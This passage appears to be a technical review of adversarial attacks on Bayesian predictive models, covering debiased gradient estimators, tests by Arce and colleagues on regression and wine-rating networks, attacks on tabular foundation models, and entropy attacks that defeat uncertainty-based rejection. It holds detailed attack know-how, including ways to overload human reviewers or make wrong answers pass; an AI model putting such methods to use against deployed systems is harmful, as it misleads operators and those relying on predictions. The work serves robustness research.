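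### Removing the bias with random levels

Increasing M reduces the bias but adds computation to every step, and the attacker rarely knows how large M has to be. Arce and colleagues therefore adapt Goda and colleagues' randomised form of multilevel Monte Carlo (MLMC), which removes the bias on average while using few samples in most steps.

The method starts from a sequence of sample sizes that double, M_ℓ = M₀2^ℓ for levels ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The expected estimate at an unlimited sample size equals the expected estimate at level 0 plus all the later corrections:

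E[g_∞] = E[g_M₀] + Σ_{ℓ≥1} E[g_M_ℓ − g_M_{ℓ−1}]

This is a telescoping sum, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Nobody can compute infinitely many corrections, so the method picks one level at random, with probability ω_ℓ, and computes only that term, Δ_ℓ. It then divides the result by ω_ℓ. A term that comes up one time in a hundred counts a hundred times as much, so the average over many repetitions is

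Σ_ℓ ω_ℓ · E[Δ_ℓ]/ω_ℓ = Σ_ℓ E[Δ_ℓ]

which is the exact gradient.

The division can also create enormous variance unless the corrections shrink quickly. An obvious way to compute Δ_ℓ is to subtract the estimate from the first half of the draws from the estimate from all of them. Goda and colleagues instead subtract the average of the estimates from both halves:

Δ_ℓ = g_M_ℓ − ½(g^A + g^B)

This construction is called antithetic. Suppose half A of the samples has an average likelihood of 0.20 and an average gradient of 0.10, and half B has 0.30 and 0.12. The ratios of gradient to likelihood are 0.50 and 0.40, which average 0.45. The pooled ratio is 0.11/0.25 = 0.44. The antithetic correction is the pooled ratio minus that average, so its size is 0.01. Subtracting only half A's ratio would give a correction of size 0.06.

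To first order, the error in a ratio is a linear function of the errors in its numerator and denominator. Each pooled average is exactly the mean of the two halves' averages, so the linear parts cancel in the correction and only the quadratic parts remain. This is why the correction is small, and its typical square falls like 1/M² as the sample grows. With the obvious construction, the linear part remains, and the squared correction seems to fall no faster than 1/M.

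### Algorithm 2

Arce and colleagues' distribution attack, Algorithm 2, starts at the unaltered input and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an invented outcome y from the target distribution.
2. Draw R levels independently, with probabilities ω_ℓ proportional to 2^(−τℓ).
3. For each level, draw M₀2^ℓ parameter values from the posterior and compute the likelihood of y and its gradient under each.
4. At level 0, use the plain ratio g_M₀. At higher levels, compute the antithetic correction from the full set of draws and its two halves.
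5. Divide each result by its level's probability and average the R results.
6. Move x′ against this average, scaled by the learning rate η, and project it back into the budget if necessary.

With τ = 1.5, the algorithm picks level 0 about 65% of the time, level 1 about 23% and level 2 about 8%. It picks level 5 about once in 280 draws, and when it does, it multiplies that level's correction by about 280.

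In the algorithm as printed, all R corrections in a step share one sampled outcome y, so raising R reduces the noise from the posterior draws but not the noise from sampling y. Drawing a new y for each correction would reduce both without requiring more posterior draws. Goda and colleagues do this in their application, with 2,000 independent outer draws per step.

Arce and colleagues checked both algorithms on a linear model, where the exact gradients are available. Histograms of the estimates appeared centred on the true values. This is evidence that the implementation is correct, but a histogram would probably not reveal an occasional enormous estimate.

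### Cost and the choice of τ

One level draw needs M₀2^ℓ posterior samples with probability ω_ℓ. Summing the geometric series gives the expected number of samples per step:

R · M₀ · (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1)))

The series converges only for τ above 1. At τ = 1.5, the expected number is about 2.2·R·M₀.

The variance sets an upper limit. If the average squared correction falls like 2^(−βℓ), the average square of the whole estimate is proportional to

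Σ_ℓ 2^(−βℓ)/ω_ℓ ∝ Σ_ℓ 2^((τ−β)ℓ)

which is finite only if τ is below β. The antithetic construction gives β = 2 at best, so τ must lie between 1 and 2. With the obvious construction β would be at most 1, and no τ could keep both the cost and the variance finite.

The best choice in this range balances computation against noise. The table assumes β = 2 at every level, including level 0. Its last column is proportional to the variance that remains after a fixed amount of computation.

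| τ | Expected samples (in units of M₀) | Relative variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 32 |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| 1.75 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 20 | 32 |

The product is smallest at τ = 1.5, halfway between the limits, and in general at τ = (1 + β)/2. Arce and colleagues set τ heuristically.

Plain nested sampling needs many more posterior draws than the unbiased estimate when the attacker wants high accuracy. For a root-mean-square error of δ, it needs on the order of δ⁻² outcomes to reduce the noise and δ⁻¹ posterior draws for each outcome to reduce the bias, or δ⁻³ draws in total. The unbiased estimate has no bias to reduce, so it needs only on the order of δ⁻² draws. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, nested sampling needs a million draws and the unbiased estimate needs ten thousand.

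Rare steps need far more posterior samples than the average. At τ = 1.5, about one level draw in 33,000 reaches level 10 or higher and needs at least 1,024·M₀ samples. An attacker with limited memory can cap the level, but the estimate then has the same bias as the plain estimate at the highest level allowed.

### When finite variance is not guaranteed

Goda and colleagues assume that the gradient of the log-likelihood is bounded and that the ratio of a single model's likelihood to the averaged likelihood has a finite u-th moment for some u above 2. They then prove that β is at least min(u, 4)/2. For a classifier, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the averaged probability of the class, so all its moments are finite if that probability is positive.

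These conditions are less likely to hold for regression. With normal noise, the gradient grows with the distance between y and the prediction, so it violates the required bound. The moment condition can also fail, because the attacker draws outcomes from the target distribution, whereas Goda and colleagues draw them from the model's own predictions. A wide target distribution produces outcomes that have almost no density under most sampled models but far more under a few.

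In the running example, even the second moment of the ratio is infinite when the epistemic variance is between 0.21 and 2.4. The attack has to cross this range because the epistemic variance is 0.03 at the start and 3.1 at the target. In this range, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Algorithm 2's estimate has finite variance, though the algorithm may still work because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

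A similar problem arose when Goda and colleagues chose 15 blood-sampling times for a drug trial. Their estimate of β was 0.80 at the initial design, too low for any valid τ. The estimate later rose to 1.36 and 1.47, both still below the τ = 1.5 they had set. They acknowledged that the variance might be infinite, although they saw no sign of this in practice.

Better posterior draws can make the debiasing largely unnecessary. In the same problem, Goda and colleagues drew parameters from a normal approximation to the posterior updated with the simulated outcome, and reweighted them. With a single draw, the biased method raised the expected information from 3.774 to 4.535, and the unbiased one reached 4.544. An attacker on a linear model with known noise can sample from the updated posterior exactly. The attacker adds the invented outcome at x′ to the training data, and one draw γ from the updated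 posterior then gives an unbiased gradient, −∇log π(y|x′,γ), without any levels.

### Where the draws come from

The posterior does not depend on the altered input, so an attacker can run MCMC once, store the draws and reuse them at every step. However, the stored draws are usually correlated. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one and the correlation decays geometrically, an average over 1,000 draws is about as precise as an average over 53 independent draws.

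Correlation between draws also affects the bias. In the point attack, neighbouring stretches of one chain are not independent, so the two factors should come from separate chains or from widely separated parts of the same chain. In Algorithm 2, the telescoping sum works only if each half of the draws behaves like a full set at the level below. The first and second halves of a stretch satisfy this once the chain has settled, but the odd and even draws don't, because draws two steps apart are less correlated than consecutive ones. Drawing at random from a long stored chain avoids these problems, but the attack then targets the average over the stored draws, not over the exact posterior.

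Independent draws from a variational approximation take little computation, but they suit the attack only if the defender predicts with the same approximation. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimated the probability that a network drawn from the posterior withstands bounded perturbations. Even for a simple network, this probability depended strongly on whether the posterior came from HMC, VI or Monte Carlo dropout, although the three methods had similar accuracy. With dropout, the estimated probability dropped sharply from 1 to 0, almost as it would for a single fixed network.

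### How many samples the attacker needs

The right number of samples depends on how the deployed model computes its prediction. Many models average a fixed, stored set of S networks, and an attacker who has those networks can differentiate the average exactly with one backward pass through each. Debiasing is then unnecessary, and with fresh posterior draws it would estimate the wrong quantity. For a classifier, the attacker can also sum over the classes, which removes all sampling noise. For regression, the attacker can draw a set of simulated outcomes once and reuse it, which makes the objective a deterministic function that standard optimisers can handle.

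Other models draw S new networks for every query. The expected divergence from the target is then L_S plus a constant, and the plain ratio with M = S fresh draws estimates its gradient without bias. Debiasing is useful mainly when the defender uses an exact formula for the PPD, or so many samples that the attacker can't process all of them at each step.

Feng and colleagues used 10 posterior samples per attack step and 100 to evaluate the resulting predictions. They found no need for more, but their task required few samples because the budgets were large and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. An attacker who wants to match a whole target distribution closely may need more.

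### Step sizes and restarts

Even unbiased gradients do not guarantee the best attack. The standard convergence result assumes that the objective has a single, sharply curved optimum, and that the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Algorithms 1 and 2 use a constant learning rate, so they keep moving randomly once they get near a solution. Shrinking the steps or averaging the last inputs reduces this movement.

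The distribution attack can also have several local minima, as the linear example showed. In their gray-box tests, Arce and colleagues ran each attack four times from different points near the original input and reported the mean and standard deviation. An attacker who keeps only the best run should choose it using a larger, fresh set of samples, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Starting points that are close together may all lead to the same local minimum, so spreading them across the whole region the budget allows gives a better search.

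### Models that predict in one pass

Some newer models produce a posterior or a PPD directly, without sampling parameters. In amortised Bayesian inference, a network trains on many simulated datasets and then estimates the posterior for a new observation almost immediately. An attacker with access to the network can differentiate its output with one backward pass, so the attack doesn't need the nested average.

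Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, tested such networks on several benchmark tasks and a problem from neuroscience. Barely noticeable changes to the observations drastically changed the predicted posterior and led to highly unrealistic predictive samples. These observations determine the posterior, so the attack changes the posterior itself, unlike an attack on x′ in a regression model. The network's posterior may also differ from the true posterior for the altered data, so a successful attack can reflect the network's approximation error more than any weakness of Bayesian inference.

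Exact inference can also be fragile. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that posteriors based on a learned likelihood are not robust to outliers in the observed data. The theorem applies to contaminated data in general and does not involve a gradient attack.

TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known one-pass predictors for tabular data. Both are transformers pretrained on many synthetic datasets. Given labelled rows as context, they return class probabilities for a new row without further training. The synthetic datasets serve as the prior, so the output approximates a posterior predictive distribution.

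In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFN and TabICL with full access to their weights and context. The attack first follows the sign of the gradient and repairs any values that violate constraints, such as a negative salary. It then runs a slower genetic search on the harder cases. On a credit-scoring dataset with a budget of 0.5, TabPFN had 8.5% robust accuracy and TabICL had 10.2%, measured on one of the two classes. The most robust of the specialised models had 52.6%. These attacks were run with the models' usual averaging over four differently preprocessed copies of the data switched off. An attacker on the default version would have to differentiate the average of the four, as with any small stored ensemble.

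These models are not unusually vulnerable to milder perturbations. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, under eight kinds of corruption that did not use the model's gradients. The most damaging kind reduced TabPFN's accuracy from 85.4% to 75.6% and XGBoost's from 82.8% to 73.7%.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked newer versions on the task of detecting malicious network traffic, without using the models' own gradients. They trained a small network to imitate each model's class probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation, and tested the altered rows on the original model. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size, to separate the effect of the gradient from general sensitivity to change.

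On one of two datasets, the attack changed TabPFN-2.5's prediction up to 54 percentage points more often than random noise did. XGBoost was almost as vulnerable, with a gap of up to 52 points. On the other dataset, TabICL's gap was 35 points at a budget of 0.05 but under 1 point at 0.5, where random noise alone changed the prediction nearly as often as the attack. The attack could change every feature freely, so some of the altered rows may not correspond to any real network traffic. Both this test and that of Djilani and colleagues counted changed or wrong labels, and neither included an attack designed to move the predicted probabilities towards a chosen target distribution.

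## Results on regression models, with full and partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on synthetic data, on three public datasets and on a small Bayesian neural network (BNN) that rates wine. For linear models, many of the reported numbers are consistent with the closed-form solutions, but some of those for synthetic data are not. Budgets are in the L2 norm unless stated otherwise.

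### Shifting the mean on synthetic data

The synthetic dataset, the basis for the earlier worked examples, has two independent standard normal covariates with true coefficients of −1 and 2. Arce and colleagues trained the model on 700 observations and attacked another 300, with a target mean of 3. They looked closely at one input with a predicted mean of −0.5. On that input, Algorithm 1, which estimates its gradients from samples, performed almost identically to the exact solution at every budget up to 0.5.

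But the reported shifts are too large for this model. An attack with budget ε can move the predictive mean by at most ε‖μ_n‖₂. With 700 training points, μ_n must be very close to (−1, 2), so the maximum shift is about 2.24ε.

| Budget | Highest mean the formula allows | Mean reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 3 |

The formula gives a budget of 1.57 for moving the mean from −0.5 to 3. Both reported shifts would require a coefficient vector of length about 12, more than five times the true length. Estimation error can't explain this gap, because the posterior standard deviation of each coefficient is only about 0.04.

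Arce and colleagues also write that every test input starts with a predicted mean below 3. With these coefficients, however, the predicted mean has a variance of 5 across inputs, so about 9% of them, or 27 of the 300, should start above 3. The paper explains neither discrepancy. The close match between Algorithm 1 and the exact solution is still evidence that the algorithm works, but the reported budgets are a poor guide to how easily an attacker can shift this model's predictions.

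### Raising uncertainty with few data or correlated covariates

For the distribution attack, Arce and colleagues used only ten training points and the target from the earlier example, which has the same mean and four times the variance. Most of the altered inputs moved away from the training data. For the input (0.43, 0.33), a budget of 1 was not enough to reach the target, and they remark that even doubling the variance would take a large move. This is consistent with the closed form, where doubling the variance with the mean held fixed takes a move of about 2.9.

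They then argue that uncertainty can be vulnerable even with a large dataset if the covariates are strongly correlated. The reasoning is sound, because the training inputs then form a narrow band, and epistemic variance grows faster across the band than along it.

To test this, they generated 1,000 points with a correlation of about 0.99 between the covariates and attacked an input at (0.35, 0.35). They report that an attack with a budget of 2 raised the predictive variance but also shifted the mean, and that the same budget had no effect on the variance when the covariates were uncorrelated. They suggest that the higher variance may have compensated for the shift in the mean.

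The closed form leaves little room for this. The covariates had variances of 10 and 20 and a covariance of 14, so the variance of the training inputs across the band is 0.134. With 700 training points and the same prior as before, the posterior variance in that direction is

1/(1 + 700 × 0.134) = 0.0106

A move of 2 straight across the band raises the predictive variance by less than 5%, whereas the target is a 300% increase. Arce and colleagues do not report the increase they observed, but no attack with this budget could have exceeded 5%.

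The shift in the mean is even harder to reconcile with the objective. The direction across the band lies only 28° from the coefficient vector, so the same move of 2 changes the predicted mean by about 3.9. That change adds roughly 7.4 to the KL divergence, while the extra variance removes less than 0.1. An attacker who minimised the divergence would instead keep the mean almost fixed, increase the variance by about 1% and lower the divergence from 0.81 to 0.79.

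Collinearity can matter much more than this in other datasets. If both covariates had variance 1 and the same correlation, the band would be far narrower, and moving 2 units across it from the centre would raise the predictive variance by about 50%. An attacker who also wants to keep the predictive mean unchanged can exploit this fully only if the direction across the band is perpendicular to the coefficient vector.

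### Three real datasets

The real-data tests used linear regression with unknown noise variance on three datasets. The wine data cover 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements each, the energy data cover 768 buildings with 8 features each, and the housing data cover 20,640 Californian districts with 8 features each. The target was twice the average training outcome for the point attack, and a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction for the distribution attack.

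The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the predicted mean and its target after the point attack, and the average KL divergence from the target after the distribution attack.

| Dataset | Distance, ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | KL, ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
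| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The point-prediction results follow the formula for a linear model, in which the shift is proportional to the budget until the mean reaches its target. On the wine data, a budget of 0.2 reduced the distance to the target by 1.87, so a budget of 0.5 should leave a distance of about 1.27. The reported distance is 1.39. On the energy data, the expected distance is 3.41 and the reported distance is 3.52.

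The attacks also made the predictions less accurate, although this was not the aim. At a budget of 0.5, the error against the true outcomes rose from 0.90 to 4.75 on wine and from 0.80 to 2.90 on energy. On housing, it rose from 0.80 to 2.31 at a budget of 0.2 and then hardly changed (2.37 at 0.5), because the point attack stops once it reaches its target.

The housing column for the distribution attack stalls for a different reason. Suppose the attacker matches the target mean perfectly but cannot change the variance. The divergence is then

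½ log(¼) + 4/2 − ½ = 0.81

The attack had practically reached this floor at a budget of 0.2. Only a higher variance could reduce the divergence further, and with so many training points the variance is almost entirely noise. The difference between 0.82 and 0.89 is well within the reported error of about 0.25.

The housing divergence at a budget of 0.5 doesn't fit this account. If the mean stops at its target and the variance stays the same, the divergence between the altered and the original prediction should level off at about 3.2, but it rose from 2.85 at a budget of 0.2 to 11.35 at 0.5. For at least some districts, the attack must have pushed the mean past its target or changed the variance considerably, and the averages do not show which.

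The same formula gives a way to compare the two attacks. If the point attack's inputs leave the variance unchanged, their distance from the target mean implies a KL divergence, which the distribution attack should at least match. (The two attacks' target means differ for individual inputs, but the average distances should be close.)

| Dataset and budget | KL implied by the point attack | KL the distribution attack reached |
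|---|---|---|
| Wine, 0.2 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Wine, 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Energy, 0.2 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
| Energy, 0.5 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Housing, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Housing, 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On wine at a budget of 0.5, the point attack would have come much closer to the target distribution than the distribution attack did. Algorithm 2 probably had not converged, or had settled in a poor local solution. The KL figures for wine and energy thus understate what a better search could do to these models.

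### What a budget of 0.5 means

A budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of the covariates, and Arce and colleagues do not state how they scaled the real covariates. But their supplement prints the 11 inputs for one wine, with values between 0.006 and 0.482. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* (2009) page lists the order of the measurements, and Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties*, give the minimum and maximum of each.

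The values appear to be scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 the highest. Converting them back gives this wine 23 mg of free and 131 mg of total sulphur dioxide per litre. Both are whole numbers to within rounding, as expected for laboratory readings.

On this scale a budget of 0.5 is large, because it allows one measurement to change by half its range, such as raising the declared alcohol content from 9.8% to 12.9%. Even a budget of 0.2 allows a change of 1.2 percentage points in alcohol. If Arce and colleagues scaled the housing data in the same way, a few extreme districts could widen a feature's range so much that a budget of 0.2 spans the values of nearly all the other districts.

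### The winery

The winery example uses the utility function introduced in the section on point attacks, but replaces the linear model with a BNN. The network has one hidden layer of three neurons, and Arce and colleagues sampled its posterior with NUTS, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. With unaltered measurements, the expected value of the chosen bottle was about 1.4. Algorithm 1 raised it to the target of 3 with a budget of 0.5.

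Ignoring noise and production cost, exp(y²/100) reaches the target of 3 only if the quality score y is about 10.5, or about 10.4 with a typical amount of noise. Tasters grade these wines from 0 to 10, according to Cortez and colleagues, and the white wines in the data score only between 3 and 9 (Arce and colleagues give the range as 3 to 8). The attack therefore succeeded by making the network predict a score that no wine could receive. An agency that capped predictions at 10 would never value a bottle above 2.72.

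This kind of extrapolation becomes extreme at larger budgets. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the same three researchers attacked an undefended BNN on the wine data with a budget of 2 and raised its error from 0.75 to more than 15.

Arce and colleagues also compared L1 and L2 budgets of 0.3 on one wine. The L1 attack changed six of the 11 measurements and used 86% of its budget on two of them, density and residual sugar. The L2 attack changed all 11. Its absolute changes add up to 0.77, compared with 0.30 for the L1 attack, so the L2 budget is much looser. Arce and colleagues propose protecting the measurements that the L1 attack targets, which seems sensible when only some measurements can be verified independently.

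Neither altered wine is believable. If the printed changes are additions to the original values, both attacks give a negative amount of sugar, −4.3 g per litre for L1 and −7.7 g per litre for L2. If they are the original values minus the altered ones, both attacks give a density below that of any wine in the dataset. Either way, a simple range check would catch them, although the example assumes that the altered report passes routine checks. An attacker could avoid this by using the projection step to keep each measurement within its permitted range, though this would probably weaken the attack.

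In the last winery test, the target was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. An attack with a budget of 0.7 moved the mean substantially and visibly widened the distribution. The probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly 0 to over 0.9.

That probability is a poor measure of the attacker's control over uncertainty. If the prediction's standard deviation stayed at about 0.75, a mean of 8.5 would be enough to give 0.9. Widening a distribution centred above 7.5 lowers the probability, so the high value came from the shift in the mean.

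### The single-step baseline

Arce and colleagues found no existing attack as general as theirs, so they built a baseline modelled on FGSM that uses a single estimated gradient. FGSM changes each of the p covariates by ε, so the total change has an L2 length of ε√p, which is 1.4ε for the synthetic data and 3.3ε for the wine data. They do not mention rescaling this change, and without it the baseline exceeds the L2 limit applied to the other attacks.

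*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) defines the usual L2 version as a step of length ε along the gradient itself. For the mean of a linear model, this single step is the best possible attack whenever no perturbation of length ε or less can reach the target.

On the synthetic data, an unscaled baseline would shift the mean by 3ε, more than the 2.24ε of the best L2 attack. A baseline rescaled to an L2 length of ε would shift the mean by 2.12ε. Arce and colleagues found the baseline comparable to the other attacks up to a budget of 0.3, which fits the rescaled version better but doesn't prove they used it.

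They also found that the baseline needed a larger budget in the winery test and gave less stable results. Overshooting may explain part of this, because a single step always uses the whole budget, even when a shorter move would reach the target, whereas Algorithm 1 can stop. A stronger baseline would take the L2 step and also choose its length. The comparison shows that repeated steps help on a curved model, but it does not test the new objectives against any alternative.

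### Averaging over candidate models

An attacker who doesn't know the defender's model can treat it as one more unknown quantity. In their supplement, Arce and colleagues give each candidate model M₁, …, M_K a weight πᵢ that expresses how plausible the attacker finds it. The attacker then targets the averaged prediction

Σᵢ πᵢ ∫ π(y|x′,γᵢ) π(γᵢ|Mᵢ,D) dγᵢ

The only extra step in both algorithms is to pick a model at random according to the weights and then draw parameters from that model's posterior. If the attacker can see some of the defender's outputs, they can use Bayes' rule to update the weights.

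Arce and colleagues did not test this average, but research on image classifiers supports the idea. Gubri and colleagues attacked ordinary networks whose weights they did not know. They argue that random initialisation and random batches make the trained weights roughly a random draw from the posterior, so the best attack should lower the posterior average of the correct class's probability. Against a known architecture, attacking posterior samples raised the success rate by 1.6 to 82 percentage points for the same amount of computation. Against unknown architectures, the change ranged from −2.3 to +83.2 points.

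Li, Guo and colleagues (*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 2023) also attacked a Bayesian substitute and improved average success on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by roughly 19 points over earlier methods. The follow-up *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) added random variation to the inputs as well as the weights, which raised average success by another 17% across ten target networks.

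These attackers only wanted a wrong label. Averaging over models can mislead an attacker who targets the variance, because the variance of the average includes the spread between the candidates' means, which the defender's single model does not have. If two equally likely candidates each have a variance of 1 and their means differ by 2, the attacker's average has a variance of 2. The attacker would believe that the variance had doubled, while the variance of the defender's model was still 1.

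### Four tests of partial knowledge

The gray-box tests used the winery setting. In each, Arce and colleagues computed the attack on one substitute BNN and applied it to the defender's. The attacker either used a different architecture, had only a third of the training data, or knew only the seven most predictive or seven least predictive of the 11 measurements.

The table shows how far the expected value remained from 3 at a budget of 0.5. The value rises steeply with quality, so the last column converts it into the corresponding score. This conversion ignores noise and cost and assumes that the attacks fell short of the target.

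| Attacker | Distance from the target value | Corresponding quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Full knowledge | about 0 | 10.5 |
| Different architecture | about 0 | 10.5 |
| Seven best measurements | 0.43 | 9.7 |
| A third of the data | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| Seven worst measurements | 1.36 | 7.0 |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't know the architecture. The attacker with the seven worst measurements closed only 15% of the distance in value, but this is still more than one point of quality. The tests with seven measurements probably combine two handicaps, because an attacker who doesn't know a measurement presumably can't alter it either.

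For the distribution attack, the target had twice the mean and standard deviation of the original prediction. Only the attacker with the seven worst measurements did clearly worse than the one with full knowledge, ending at a divergence of 19.63 for a budget of 0.5. The attacker with the seven best measurements did better than the one with full knowledge at small budgets. A fully informed attacker could have chosen the same altered input, so either the white-box search missed a better solution or the difference is noise from the four runs of each attack. The distribution attack fell short in a similar way on the wine data with a linear model.

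### A linear case in which the attack did not transfer

Arce and colleagues describe the loss from partial knowledge as modest, but their supplement contains a much less favourable case for the attacker, using the synthetic linear model. The attacker knew the type of model but had a different dataset from the same source and used a prior variance of ½ instead of 1. The point attack worked about as well as with full knowledge up to a budget of 0.3 and considerably worse beyond it. The distribution attack, which aimed for the same mean and four times the variance, failed at every budget.

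The difference probably comes from the targets. In the winery test the attacker wanted to double the mean, and almost all of the initial divergence from such a target comes from the gap between the means (about 19.2 out of 20.0 in the linear wine model). Any reasonable substitute model shows which changes raise the predicted quality, so the attack transfers even if the attacker is wrong about the variance.

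An attacker who wants to change only the variance must keep the mean fixed, which requires knowing the defender's coefficients accurately. If the attacker and defender each have ten training points, their estimates of each coefficient will typically differ by about 0.4. A move of 2 that leaves the mean unchanged in the attacker's model then shifts the defender's mean by about 0.8, which adds roughly 0.2 to the divergence. With full knowledge, the same move would reduce the divergence by 0.49, so the attacker loses about 40% of the benefit on average and could lose all of it with an unlucky dataset.

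With 700 training points, the attacker's and defender's estimates would nearly agree, but at that size even a fully informed attacker could hardly change the variance. The supplement doesn't give the sample size for this test. Arce and colleagues take the attack's failure as a sign that secrecy about the model and its data can protect a defender. The linear case supports this for attacks on uncertainty alone, but the winery results suggest that secrecy protects much less against an attacker who mainly wants to move the mean.

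## Results on classifiers that use uncertainty to reject inputs

In selective prediction, a classifier passes inputs with high predictive entropy to a person or a slower check. The entropy threshold has to catch both unfamiliar inputs, such as a letter shown to a network trained only on digits, and familiar inputs that an attacker has manipulated. None of the network's labels is correct for an unfamiliar input.

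An attacker can defeat this system in two ways. Raising the entropy of good inputs makes the system reject them, which overloads the reviewers and may push the operator to loosen the threshold. Lowering the entropy of bad inputs makes the system accept wrong answers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) defines both attacks on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If S(x) is a score that is high for familiar inputs, the attacker minimises S within the budget for a familiar input and maximises it for an unfamiliar one. The paper reports that two existing detectors resist one of these attacks but not the other, so a detector has to be tested against both.

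### Digits and letters

Arce and colleagues tested both directions on a small BNN with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They trained it on the MNIST digits with VI, using a normal approximation that captures some of the correlations between weights. The unfamiliar inputs came from notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in the same format. Without an attack, entropy was mostly low for the digits and higher for the letters, which is the difference a detector needs to tell them apart.

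For digits, the target was the uniform distribution over the ten classes, which has an entropy of 2.30. For letters, the target had all its probability on one class. The L2 budget went up to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the full budget evenly over all 784 pixels changes each by only 0.018.

At a budget of 0.5, the point attack raised the entropy of the digits so much that Arce and colleagues call the network nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but the same budget almost removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. With the distribution attack, it was also harder to lower the entropy of letters than to raise that of digits, and the entropy of digits rose more than under the point attack.

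Arce and colleagues do not explain why raising entropy is easier, but the formula for predictive entropy suggests a reason. The attacker can raise the entropy of the averaged prediction either by making the sampled networks less confident or by making them disagree. The entropy is low only if nearly all of them are confident in the same class. Suppose that five of ten networks classify a digit as a 4 and five as a 9, all with full confidence. To make the entropy low, the attacker has to switch five networks without changing the predictions of the others, and if even one still disagrees, the entropy remains at 0.33 nats.

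*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence in ordinary networks, which looks like the opposite result. But it measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. A standard PGD attack creates this gap by making confident answers wrong, which is a different task from making an unfamiliar image look familiar.

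To measure the practical effect, Arce and colleagues mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, then measured accuracy on the share of images with the lowest entropy. Accuracy was high before the attack because the filter kept mostly digits, but it dropped sharply at every threshold afterwards. They take this as a sign that entropy no longer separates the two sets. However, the attack does not keep a digit's predicted label fixed while raising its entropy, so part of the drop may come from digits that the network now misclassifies.

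They also ran the point attack on a deep ensemble, a group of ordinary networks trained separately, by treating its members as posterior samples. This required almost no change to the algorithm. They plot the resulting entropies without discussing them, so the work of Galil and El-Yaniv, described below, provides better evidence on ensembles.

### Average selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues had studied the same question a year earlier, using larger networks and allowing much larger perturbations. Their max-norm limit of 0.3 on MNIST allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, about 17 times the largest change allowed in the test on digits and letters.

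Each test produces one number, the average selective accuracy. The test set is half good images and half bad ones. The evaluator rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the images, computes the accuracy on the rest each time, and averages the results. If the network labels every good image correctly and every bad one wrongly, rejecting at random gives 50%.

Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the score of a perfect detector and 12.5% as the score of the worst possible one, which rejects all the good images first. Both figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the rejection rate goes from 0% to 50%. In fact the line is curved, because the number of remaining images shrinks. After a perfect detector has rejected a fraction r of the images, all of them bad, the accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r). Averaging this up to r = 0.5, and counting 100% from there on, gives

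0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 = 84.7%

The same calculation gives a corrected limit of 15.3% for the worst detector. Several networks scored almost exactly 15.3% under attack, so they did about as badly as the worst detector.

### Making unfamiliar images look safe

Feng and colleagues took the unfamiliar half of each network's test from a second dataset: clothing for the digit network, digits for the clothing network, and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network. They attacked only the unfamiliar images, using 40 steps of PGD to lower the predictive entropy. The table gives the average percentage selective accuracy before and after the attack.

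| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 → 47.2 | 77.6 → 45.1 | not trained |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 → 20.0 | 77.1 → 21.4 | 77.5 → 15.3 |
| Mean-field VI | 83.9 → 18.0 | 75.3 → 16.8 | 79.2 → 15.3 |
| Function-space VI | 84.1 → 15.5 | 76.8 → 15.2 | 80.5 → 15.2 |

Before the attack, the MNIST networks scored close to the maximum of 84.7%. Afterwards, all the networks except those sampled with HMC scored far below chance. On CIFAR-10, the networks rejected nearly every valid photograph before rejecting any images of house numbers. Tightening the rejection threshold in response would make things worse, because the system would discard correct answers and keep wrong ones.

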